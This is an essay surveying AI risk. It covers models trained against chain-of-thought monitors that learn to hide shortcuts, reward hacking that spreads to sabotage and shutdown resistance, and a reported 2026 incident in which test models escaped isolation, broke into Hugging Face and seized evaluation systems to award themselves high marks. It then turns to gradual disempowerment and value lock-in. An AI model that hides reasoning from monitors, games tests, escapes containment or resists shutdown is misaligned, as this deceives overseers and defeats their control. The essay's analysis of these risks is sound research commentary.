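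*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model used words associated with cheating 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If cheating itself increased by about 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

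This was a small run that did not contribute to any product. Google compared it with a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and that model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline. By the end of the first run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning had become less reliable but not useless.

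The accident repeats the proxy problem, this time in how cheating is detected. Google wanted less cheating, and the model's written admission was a good sign of cheating only as long as nobody rewarded the model for leaving it out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google says it avoids training models against its monitors for this reason.

Further training may repair the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about their final output. This helped all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less revealing, in one case through training against a monitor. But OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), expects the underlying trend to make monitoring harder. More intelligent models can do more without writing out their reasoning,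 and some kinds of training give models more control over what they write.

### Whether cheating on tests leads to worse behaviour

A model that cheats only on programming exercises is a nuisance, but it would be much more dangerous if learning to cheat also made it dishonest or destructive in other situations.

Programming tests are easy to cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* lists three ways. A program can return an object that is treated as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. It can also exit with the code for success before the tests run, or rewrite the test report to show "passed".

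In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing tricks like these, then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the company's real programming tasks, where the tricks worked. Once the model was cheating in more than 2% of its attempts, it began to do worse on all six of the researchers' measures of other bad behaviour. When they later asked it to work on the code of an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the project about 12% of the time. In a comparison run on the same tasks, they discouraged cheating, and the model's behaviour did not get worse in the same way.

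The researchers also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its other bad behaviour by 75–90%, although it still cheated. This suggests that much of the spread from cheating to other bad behaviour came from what cheating implied about the model's character. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may associate breaking rules with characters who do other bad things, and permission removes that implication.

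Mia Taylor and colleagues found a similar spread in 2025 after training models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing an answer with the keywords that a crude grader counts. Some of the models then gave unrelated harmful advice and resisted being shut down. The follow-up to Anthropic's work, which used training outside a company's production system, found only "some" of the effect, according to its title. These experiments show that cheating can spread to other behavior, but researchers designed them to make cheating likely, so they are poor evidence of how often it spreads in ordinary training.

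An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 happened without such a design. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports the account of Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI was testing new models in an isolated environment, where the models found that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks, but they would lose points if the evaluators noticed. The models got out onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts code and AI models, to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. Within a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high marks.

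Here cheating on a test led the models to do things to another company that we would consider crimes if people had done them. But they still did all of it for the test score. According to a summary published with Christiano's lectures, the models did not treat humans as obstacles and did not try to take over completely.

### Christiano's warning, and the case that faults get fixed

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots such as ChatGPT usable, so his doubts about it deserve some attention. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and nobody could stop them.

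Christiano asks what would happen if AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way as the models of July 2026. His argument starts from the faults described above. Training rewards high scores, so it produces systems that aim for them, including by cheating. Penalties for cheating sometimes produce systems that cheat more cleverly. A capable enough system would score higher if the people who might notice and correct it were distracted, or if it controlled their computers.

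He has no model that produces a probability. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hopes it is much lower because they will probably take more care. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. Either his view changed quickly or "high" can mean something like 15%, which most people would consider very high for a disaster of this kind.

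The more reassuring view is that these are ordinary engineering faults. OpenAI found and removed the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. Engineers write such reports after most large failures, and this makes their systems more reliable.

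Recent models cheat less by at least one measure. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which gave AI agents 25 scenarios where they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other developers, including Google DeepMind and Nvidia, had rates of 10% or more. Since some companies have much lower rates than others, developers can evidently reduce cheating by working on it.

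Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance is more than 98%. A low rate is also less reassuring if models have learned to avoid only the kinds of cheating that evaluators can detect, as happened with written admissions in Google's accidental run. TechRadar's report doesn't indicate that this explains the new scores, but a test of visible cheating can't rule it out.

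The two views are more compatible than they seem. Mowshowitz thinks companies are getting better at correcting everyday faults while catastrophic risks grow, because more capable models can do more damage and better disguise what they do. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano likewise describes the harm so far as "very small-scale". He worries about the same faults in much more powerful systems, and success with chatbots is only weak evidence about those systems.

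### What would put a fault beyond repair

OpenAI could repair GPT-4o because users noticed its flattery and complained, most of the damage built up gradually, and the company still had the previous version and full control of its own computers. Wiener described a dangerous machine in nearly the opposite situation, where people lack the information to intervene and the machine finishes acting before they can.

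People's ability to see the fault is likely to fail first. Users can recognise flattery, but few could spot a deliberate flaw in a long program or a scientific analysis. A model might also behave well whenever it detected a test. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to be so hard to follow that people will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. If the checkers were trained in a similar way, they might share the fault or approve work that only looks good.

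Even a visible fault is hard to repair if the system has already done something irreversible. A chatbot mostly affects the world through what its users decide to do, so they have time to reconsider. An agent that can send money, change software or operate equipment can act without waiting for a user to decide. Giving agents fewer powers and requiring human approval for some actions would preserve some of that time, but a company racing its competitors has a reason to avoid such delays.

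The last safeguard is the ability to switch a system off or return to an earlier version. OpenAI's models of July 2026 came closest to defeating this safeguard, because they gained control of some of the machines that ran their own evaluation. A system that had copied itself to computers elsewhere could survive a shutdown at the company that made it. Returning to an earlier version would also help little if that version had the same fault, or if hospitals and banks had come to depend on abilities that only the new one had.

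In Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano says that risk assessment and governance are probably "not mature enough to notice when things are starting to go off the rails". Developers could test this by planting known faults in models and asking independent teams to find and remove them, without telling the teams what to look for. If the teams succeeded even with the most capable models, and the repairs held in situations the training had not covered, the optimistic view would have much better support than the repair of GPT-4o gives it. If the faults only stopped appearing on the teams' own tests, Christiano would have more reason to worry.

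## Gradual loss of human influence through reasonable choices

People could also lose control even if AI systems do what their users ask. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people might hand over work and decisions to AI a little at a time, usually for good reasons, until they had no real say in the economy, culture or politics. This could happen without any AI seizing power or any sudden jump in AI's abilities.

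Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why large institutions serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people to keep them running. A government that let its workers starve would soon run out of officials, soldiers and taxpayers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society.

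David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Slavery is a hard case for this claim, because Caribbean sugar planters needed their slaves' labour and still worked many of them to death when they could cheaply buy others. People therefore seem safer if they are hard to replace, and AI could remove that protection for almost everyone.

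### What AI would replace

Most adults live on wages, and they can influence the economy by leaving bad employers and buying from companies that make what they like. If AI did most jobs more cheaply, fewer people could pressure employers by quitting, and people would account for a smaller share of all spending. Companies would sell more to other companies and their AI systems, which need chips and electricity but not food or schools. Duvenaud expects investors to stop funding universities because machines would give a better return than educated people. People would also lose political influence, since the companies that gained from AI could spend more on lobbying while governments collected less tax from wages.

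Culture depends on people's attention and on what they choose to pass on. In the past, an idea that ruined its followers tended not to spread far, because they grew poor or died. If machines produced everything, a culture could make people helpless without dying out. Even the researcher Tom Davidson, who criticizes the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, considers this one of its best points. AI would also supply more of the news, stories and company that shape what people want. Anyone who came to admire handing decisions to AI would shop and vote accordingly.

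A state needs taxes, officials and soldiers. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions. A government that lived on taxes from a few AI companies would lose little if its citizens stopped working, and machines could do its policing without refusing orders. Elections might continue, but people would have less power between votes. Duvenaud adds that governments don't put their most important decisions to a vote, and that nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons, although Switzerland came close in 1962, when voters rejected a ban on them. Because the state also enforces property rights, people who lost influence over it could lose their savings too.

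### A firm, a ministry and a voter

In a hypothetical country, ten million workers each pay $10,000 a year in tax, or $100 billion in total, and AI companies pay another $20 billion. An insurance company there replaces its claims staff with AI. Its rivals have already done so and cut their prices, so a manager who refused would lose customers and eventually have to cut the jobs anyway. Customers are pleased to get an answer in minutes.

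Other employers do the same, and six million people lose their jobs. Tax from workers falls to $40 billion. The finance ministry raises taxes on the AI companies, which have grown enormously and now pay $100 billion. It gives the money to people without work. The policy is humane, and the country is richer than before.

Parliament then considers a law that would require human approval for important decisions in hospitals, banks and courts. The AI companies warn that they might move abroad. The ministry compares what it could lose:

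| Annual revenue at stake | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All workers strike for a month | $8.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| A quarter of the AI companies' business moves abroad | $5 billion | $25 billion |

Officials advise against the law. One voter, who used to work at the insurance company, would like people to make such decisions. She asks her AI assistant how the law would affect her, and it truthfully answers that her monthly payment would probably shrink. She votes for the party that promises to protect the payment.

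Nobody in this story has lied or tried to seize power. Each person could have chosen differently only by accepting a disadvantage that others avoided, and the next proposal for human oversight will be even less likely to succeed. Countries would put similar pressure on each other, as AI developers already do.

If the manager, the officials and the voter would all prefer a society in which people made the decisions, but nobody could restore it, they would be heading for an undesired dystopia in Ord's sense. They aren't there yet, because their country is comfortable and might still change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could lose their influence while remaining numerous, prosperous and formally in charge. It counts the loss as permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain it.

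Duvenaud expects a long and pleasant period in which people live in something like luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes when land or energy runs short, because keeping a few people on an acre might then look "criminally decadent" if the same resources could run millions of digital minds. If those minds had good lives, some philosophers would not call the result a dystopia. Duvenaud fears that competition would instead favour beings that grow for the sake of growing.

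### Slow loss and sudden takeover

Paul Christiano described a similar process in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The part he called "going out with a whimper" extends the problem of proxies to a whole society. In this scenario, AI makes institutions much better at whatever is easy to measure, so the police reduce complaints by hiding their failures, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. Investors still own the companies, but their advisers deceive them into thinking they have an effect on the world. People do get richer for a while, and experts disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

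Christiano described AI that pursues the wrong target. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose their influence even if each system did what its developer wanted.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts sudden and slow routes to catastrophe. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids.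 Society might survive any of these problems alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

Gradual disempowerment builds up in the same way but needn't end in a collapse. The power stations could keep running and the shops could stay full. A gradual loss also doesn't fit easily with Ord's view, which Kasirzadeh quotes, that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event". The decisive moment would be when people could no longer reverse the loss, and they might not notice it.

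The two routes also have different warning signs. Tests of a new model can show whether it tries to escape or deceive, but not whether a ministry has come to depend on the model's developer.

### How far people already hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models grade the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a check against human graders, more than 95% of the AI grades were within one level of the human grade, a fairly lenient test with so few levels.

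The team looked for three dangers. A conversation might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about being followed. A user might let Claude decide what is right and wrong. Or a user might hand over personal decisions and actions, such as writing every message to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was a severe risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases a day.

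The rates varied widely by subject. At least one of the three dangers was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, users had done something that didn't reflect their own values, typically sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. One complaint was "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always report it to the chatbot.

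Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose over the year. The cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. Users also gave these higher-risk conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate fell below average when there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values, but not when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore unintentionally encourage this dependence, much as OpenAI encouraged flattery in GPT-4o.

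These findings concern people's private lives, and losing one's judgement in a love affair is very different from losing influence over an economy. The study suggests the two may be connected, because people who work with AI will probably outcompete those who work without it. If AI distorts their judgement, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody chose. The study doesn't test whether this is happening.

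In 2025, people seemed to use chatbots at work mostly as helpers. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that about 27% of messages from consumer accounts in June 2025 were about work. The most common work request was for writing help, and about two-thirds of writing requests, at work or elsewhere, asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied. The study left out company accounts and predates agents that could do many longer tasks without help.

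In politics, the evidence is mainly individual cases. Sharma and colleagues mention that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked AI services for a second opinion. The next month Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and the task of keeping public contracts free of corruption. Reducing corruption is a good reason to hand over a decision. These cases show that politicians are willing to consult AI, but not how often it changes what they do.

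### Whether people would keep control

Davidson doubts that people would lose economic power just because they lost their wages. Somebody would own the machines and receive all the income. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people, who could still vote. Davidson instead expects wealth and power to become concentrated in a few people. He guesses that extreme concentration and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as a future in which *everyone* loses power even though developers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI.

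Duvenaud replies that owning the old sources of wealth may not be enough. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the new wealth went to others. People could grow richer and still be in trouble. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of income falls from 100% to 5%. They would be five times as rich, but if the price of land also rose a hundredfold, they could afford only a twentieth as much of it.

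The British monarchy is another example of authority without control. The tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends it. However, kings knew they were losing power, and this history looks more like a sudden takeover than a gradual one. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II fled when his opponents invited an army from abroad. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep a small share of the wealth forever, yet he estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what people value will be destroyed by 2100. The outcome Davidson considers more likely would also be bad for most people, since they would depend on the goodwill of a few owners.

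AI could also represent people better than they represent themselves. Davidson points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an improvement. Everyone could have an assistant that followed politics for them, and leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so he thinks their leaders could agree to stop.

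But companies and governments would have AI advisers too, and could afford much more computing power. Today, someone suing a large company can win by having a cleverer lawyer, but a cheap AI assistant might have little chance against the best system a company could buy. Duvenaud also expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves. Millions of assistants with different instructions would struggle to act together, as the agents in *Worse Together* did on a small scale. Davidson's proposal depends heavily on how much a stronger AI would gain in such a contest, which is still unknown.

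The history of automation is somewhat reassuring. Over the last two centuries, machines took over most farm work, which had once employed most people, yet many more people gained the vote. Duvenaud argues that this happened because states still needed people. Former farm workers moved to factories and offices, and countries with educated, free citizens had stronger economies and armies. If AI could do both the old jobs and the new ones, people would have no other work to move into.

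Countries with a lot of oil offer a partial test, because their governments can live on oil money instead of taxing their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that such countries tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Norway was already a firmly established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. It is also encouraging that rich countries support many millions of pensioners whose work they no longer need, and that politicians are careful not to offend them because they vote. But younger voters have a reason to protect pensions, because they expect to claim them later. AI systems that gained political influence would have no such reason to protect human incomes.

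*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Mass unemployment might well provoke a political reaction that stopped that progress. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, acknowledges disagreement about how serious the problem is and says it is unclear what anyone could do about it.

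Davidson would leave much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and they will have better AI to help them. This is sensible if they can still act once they understand the problem. But in the story of the ministry, parliament could have passed its law most easily before the government depended on the AI companies. At that point six million people still had their jobs, and few of them saw any need for the law.

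## When a flawed idea of a good future becomes permanent

Suppose people keep control of AI and use it well by their own standards. They end war and poverty, and nearly everyone is happy. They could still be wrong about what makes a future good, and advanced AI might let them make the mistake permanent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think such mistakes would be easy to make. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach. They argue that very few futures would qualify unless somebody deliberately aimed for the best.

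### What a common-sense utopia might get wrong

Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would gladly leave such a world to their descendants.

People living in a seemingly good future would still have to answer questions that divide philosophers, such as how many people there should be, and a wrong answer might not make anyone unhappy. If every happy life adds value, a population of a hundred billion would miss out on a great deal of it, because vastly more people could have lived across the galaxy. Those people would never exist, so they couldn't complain. But if a life has to be long and very good before it makes the world better, filling the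 galaxy with contented but short-lived digital workers could make things worse.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. Some think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, some think getting what you want matters, and others add goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty. This disagreement seldom makes a practical difference today, because health, education and money help on all three views. It would matter far more to people who could design new minds. They might fill the galaxy with machines in constant bliss that have no friends and learn nothing. That future would be close to ideal if only pleasure matters, but nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge are essential.

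People would also have to decide how much suffering to allow for the sake of freedom, whether a trillion copies of the best possible life would be as good as a trillion different lives, and whether to settle other star systems. Some environmentalists might want to keep most of the universe as a nature reserve, which others would see as wasting nearly all of it. Often no answer to such questions is safe on every reasonable moral view.

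Moorhouse and MacAskill take the present as a warning, with animal farming as their main example. People with very different values also think something is going terribly wrong. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases, and many religious believers think most of humanity follows the wrong faith. Their complaints show that growing richer has not brought the world close to what most moral traditions would call a good state. They don't prove that any particular catastrophe is happening, since these people can't all be right.

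### Multiplying instead of adding

A single mistake could greatly reduce the value of the future if that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety, each scored from 0 to 1. A low score on any one factor would then make the whole product low.

| Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Ten factors at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Nine factors at 1 and one at 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
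| Ten factors at 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

Ten fairly good scores therefore produce a future with about a ninth of the possible value, and so does one bad score among nine perfect ones. Even ten scores of 0.93 produce slightly less than half.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers a model in which a future's value is the product of five factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average future then has only 3% of the maximum value, and three-quarters of futures have less than 3.4%. By the same calculation, fewer than one in a thousand reach half the maximum.

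These results depend on multiplying the factors. If the factors were added instead, ten scores of 0.8 would make a future 80% as good as possible. Multiplying makes sense for a factor like consciousness, because without consciousness there is nobody to be happy or free. It is less convincing for variety, since many people would see great value in a trillion happy lives even if they were all alike.

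The model also assumes that the scores are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably handle other questions well too. If the five scores were always equal, the average future would have 17% of the maximum value instead of 3%, and 13% of futures would reach half the maximum.

A more serious objection is that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative. People might create so many miserable digital minds, or spread so many suffering wild animals to other planets, that an empty universe would have been better. The model would have to count the bad things separately and subtract them, because if it simply allowed negative factors, two of them would multiply to a positive number. MacAskill says the series is generally about making good futures better, but accepts that risks of astronomical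 suffering might be the top priority for people with some values.

### Which moral views escape the conclusion

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to compare the value of different futures. A future has half the value of the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay, applies this method to a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Almost everyone would choose the guarantee, and the summary acknowledges that intuition strongly favours it, but concludes that the intuition is mistaken.

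The conclusion follows most easily for people who think value grows in proportion to the amount of resources used well, as many utilitarians do. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. On this view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value of the best future.

Someone could instead hold that value has a ceiling and that a common-sense utopia is already near it. Whether this view avoids the conclusion depends on how it counts bad things. If it totals good and bad things separately, a tiny proportion of bad can ruin a huge civilisation. If people settled every star system they could reach and put one part in 10²² of their resources to bad use, they would produce a star system's worth of bad things, enough to cancel more than half the value of everything good.

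The view that avoids this subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, but it also has strange results. If a million galaxies full of misery exactly balanced a million galaxies full of happiness, the future would be no better than extinction, but adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. If there is also no limit to how bad a future can be, someone with this view might prefer extinction to a small risk of a terrible future.

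Many readers will find these results easier to accept than a 90% chance of extinction. They can also reject the method, which assumes that any two futures are comparable in value. But even if the method is right, hardly anyone would call a world of a hundred billion free and happy people a dystopia. The argument gives reason to fear a dystopia only if a single mistake could destroy nearly all the value, as in Bostrom's rich society without consciousness, or make the total value negative.

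### How a mistake could outlast its makers

No set of values has lasted unchanged for very long. Rulers die, children disagree with their parents, subjects rebel, foreigners invade, and new technology upsets old arrangements. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove nearly all of these sources of change if it could do any job as well and as cheaply as a person.

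First, such AI would let a society preserve its values exactly. A constitution on paper needs interpreters, who may change its meaning. The society could instead store an AI system that understood the constitution and could judge new cases. Error-correcting codes, which detect and repair damaged data, could protect the stored system for millions of years, especially if copies were kept in many places.

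AI systems with the same values could then do the work of officials and soldiers. Their values might drift as they learned, so for important decisions the institution could restart an original copy, explain the situation and follow its judgement. If one institution already dominated the world, its AI systems could outnumber any opponents and watch them closely enough to stop them from building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions, until a more powerful alien civilisation arrived or usable energy ran out.

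They claim only that this would be feasible, not that anyone will do it. It also requires developers to make AI reliably pursue chosen goals, which they can't yet do. One of the more extreme ways to keep the institution's values from drifting would be to halt any reasoning that might change them, including philosophy, but that would also halt the reasoning most likely to reveal a mistake in them.

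Well-meaning people could also want such permanence. MacAskill's essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), points out that leaving the future open might seem reckless to anyone who fears that fascists could take over later. Another respectable motive is preventing extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also be permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the future 5% less valuable. If the freer future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

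If the government dissolved after a century, the loss would be tiny compared with the whole future, and the precaution would be worthwhile. The 5% is also only an illustration. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* guesses that most lock-ins leading away from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the possible value.

Permanent control could begin with temporary control. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of holding power for ten years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, doubling the period each time. If the risk of losing power stays at 10% per period, the government will eventually fall, but it has a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. If it can halve the risk each period, it has about an 81% chance of never falling. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

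The people living under such a government might have no complaints. MacAskill expects that a dictator with advanced AI would more likely rule over people and digital minds designed to approve of the regime than over subjects who secretly hate it, as many do in novels such as *The Handmaid's Tale*. The dictator wouldn't need to spy on them. This would be a desired dystopia in Ord's sense.

A democracy could also make a flawed idea of a good future permanent, though in a milder form. If parents and AI developers could choose the values of each new generation, they would naturally choose the ones they were sure were right. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. Moral progress may depend on the same process, which would end if each generation's values were exact copies of the last. In an interview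 with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill notes that a handful of AI companies currently decide the character of AI systems that may make more and more of society's decisions.

The first division of space could also last even if no one designed a population or a constitution to preserve it. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims it first can keep it. MacAskill estimates that the sun produces enough energy in a few minutes or hours to send small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all other reachable galaxies. A first-come rule would favour whoever was strongest, and an auction would favour the richest. Even a rule meant to be fair might give vast resources to people who would waste them, with no chance to redistribute them.

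All this is speculation about technology nobody has built, and every past empire that was supposed to last forever has changed or fallen. MacAskill answers that a ball on a roulette wheel also moves unpredictably until it settles. His comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it doesn't show that change is about to stop. The same methods could also protect liberal democracy from its enemies, so permanence is dangerous only to the extent that what people preserve is flawed.

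### Aircraft exist although few shapes fly

Almost none of the ways to shape metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. Good futures could likewise be a small share of possible futures and still be likely, because people want them and hardly anyone wants a terrible one. The product model does not account for what people want, because it draws its scores at random.

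Lukas Gloor, who focuses on preventing suffering, concedes much of this. Extremely good outcomes seem a lot more likely to Gloor than extremely bad ones, because a future civilisation would want to bring about the good ones, and an extremely bad outcome requires things to go wrong in very specific ways. Gloor thinks it reasonable to assume that moderately good and moderately bad outcomes are about equally likely.

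This is a good reason to doubt that the worst futures are likely to happen by accident. It is a weaker argument against the likelihood of a comfortable future that contains one great mistake. Aircraft engineers agree on what counts as flying and can try another design after a crash, but people in a flawed utopia might see nothing wrong, and after a lock-in they could not try again.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, examines whether people would aim well enough at a good future. They might all come to agree on what is good and want to bring it about. There is some evidence for this, since people with very different beliefs already value health, wealth and freedom, and most societies have abandoned slavery. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement may not last once people have plenty of both and must decide what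 to do with them. Differences in values that matter little now could then lead people to want very different futures.

Past moral progress also depended partly on victims who protested and went on strike, which chickens can't do and digital minds might not do. And since we got our values from history, it is unsurprising that history seems to have moved towards them.

Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes of fact and logic, but people would have to want their advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry out their plans, not whether the plans are wrong. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded.

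People may not become much more generous as they get richer, even though another house adds little to the life of someone who already has ten. Today's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the $800 billion that a 5% return on their wealth of about $16 trillion would bring in. Some selfish wishes are also unlimited, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

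Forethought thinks general agreement is unlikely and puts more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who cared about digital minds could likewise pay others to treat those minds well, if doing so was cheap.

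Trade works badly between groups that each want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Two religions that both want to fill the universe with temples to their own god have little to offer each other. Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power, because those people may not include anyone with the best values.

Threats could turn bargaining into a source of suffering. Someone who cared nothing for animals could threaten to torture a great many of them unless an animal lover paid. Like Matt in Daniel's example, this person would want only obedience, but the animals would really suffer if the animal lover refused. On views that give bad things more weight than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. The essay includes little about how to prevent such threats, partly because publicity could make them more common.

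MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after considering the arguments for agreement and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. The estimate is an average measured against an extremely high standard, not the probability of a good future. It doesn't show how much of the shortfall would come from dystopias and how much from pleasant worlds that could have been far larger or better.

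### Aiming for a state that keeps options open

If nobody knows what the best future looks like, choosing one now and building it would be a mistake. Many utopias since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian to modern readers. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), another essay by MacAskill, proposes aiming for a "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society could find its way to a near-best future. He compares this to a teenager getting a good education without having a career in mind. A viatopia would have wealth, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. Many different futures would remain possible, and people would have the time and motivation to examine their values before making irreversible decisions.

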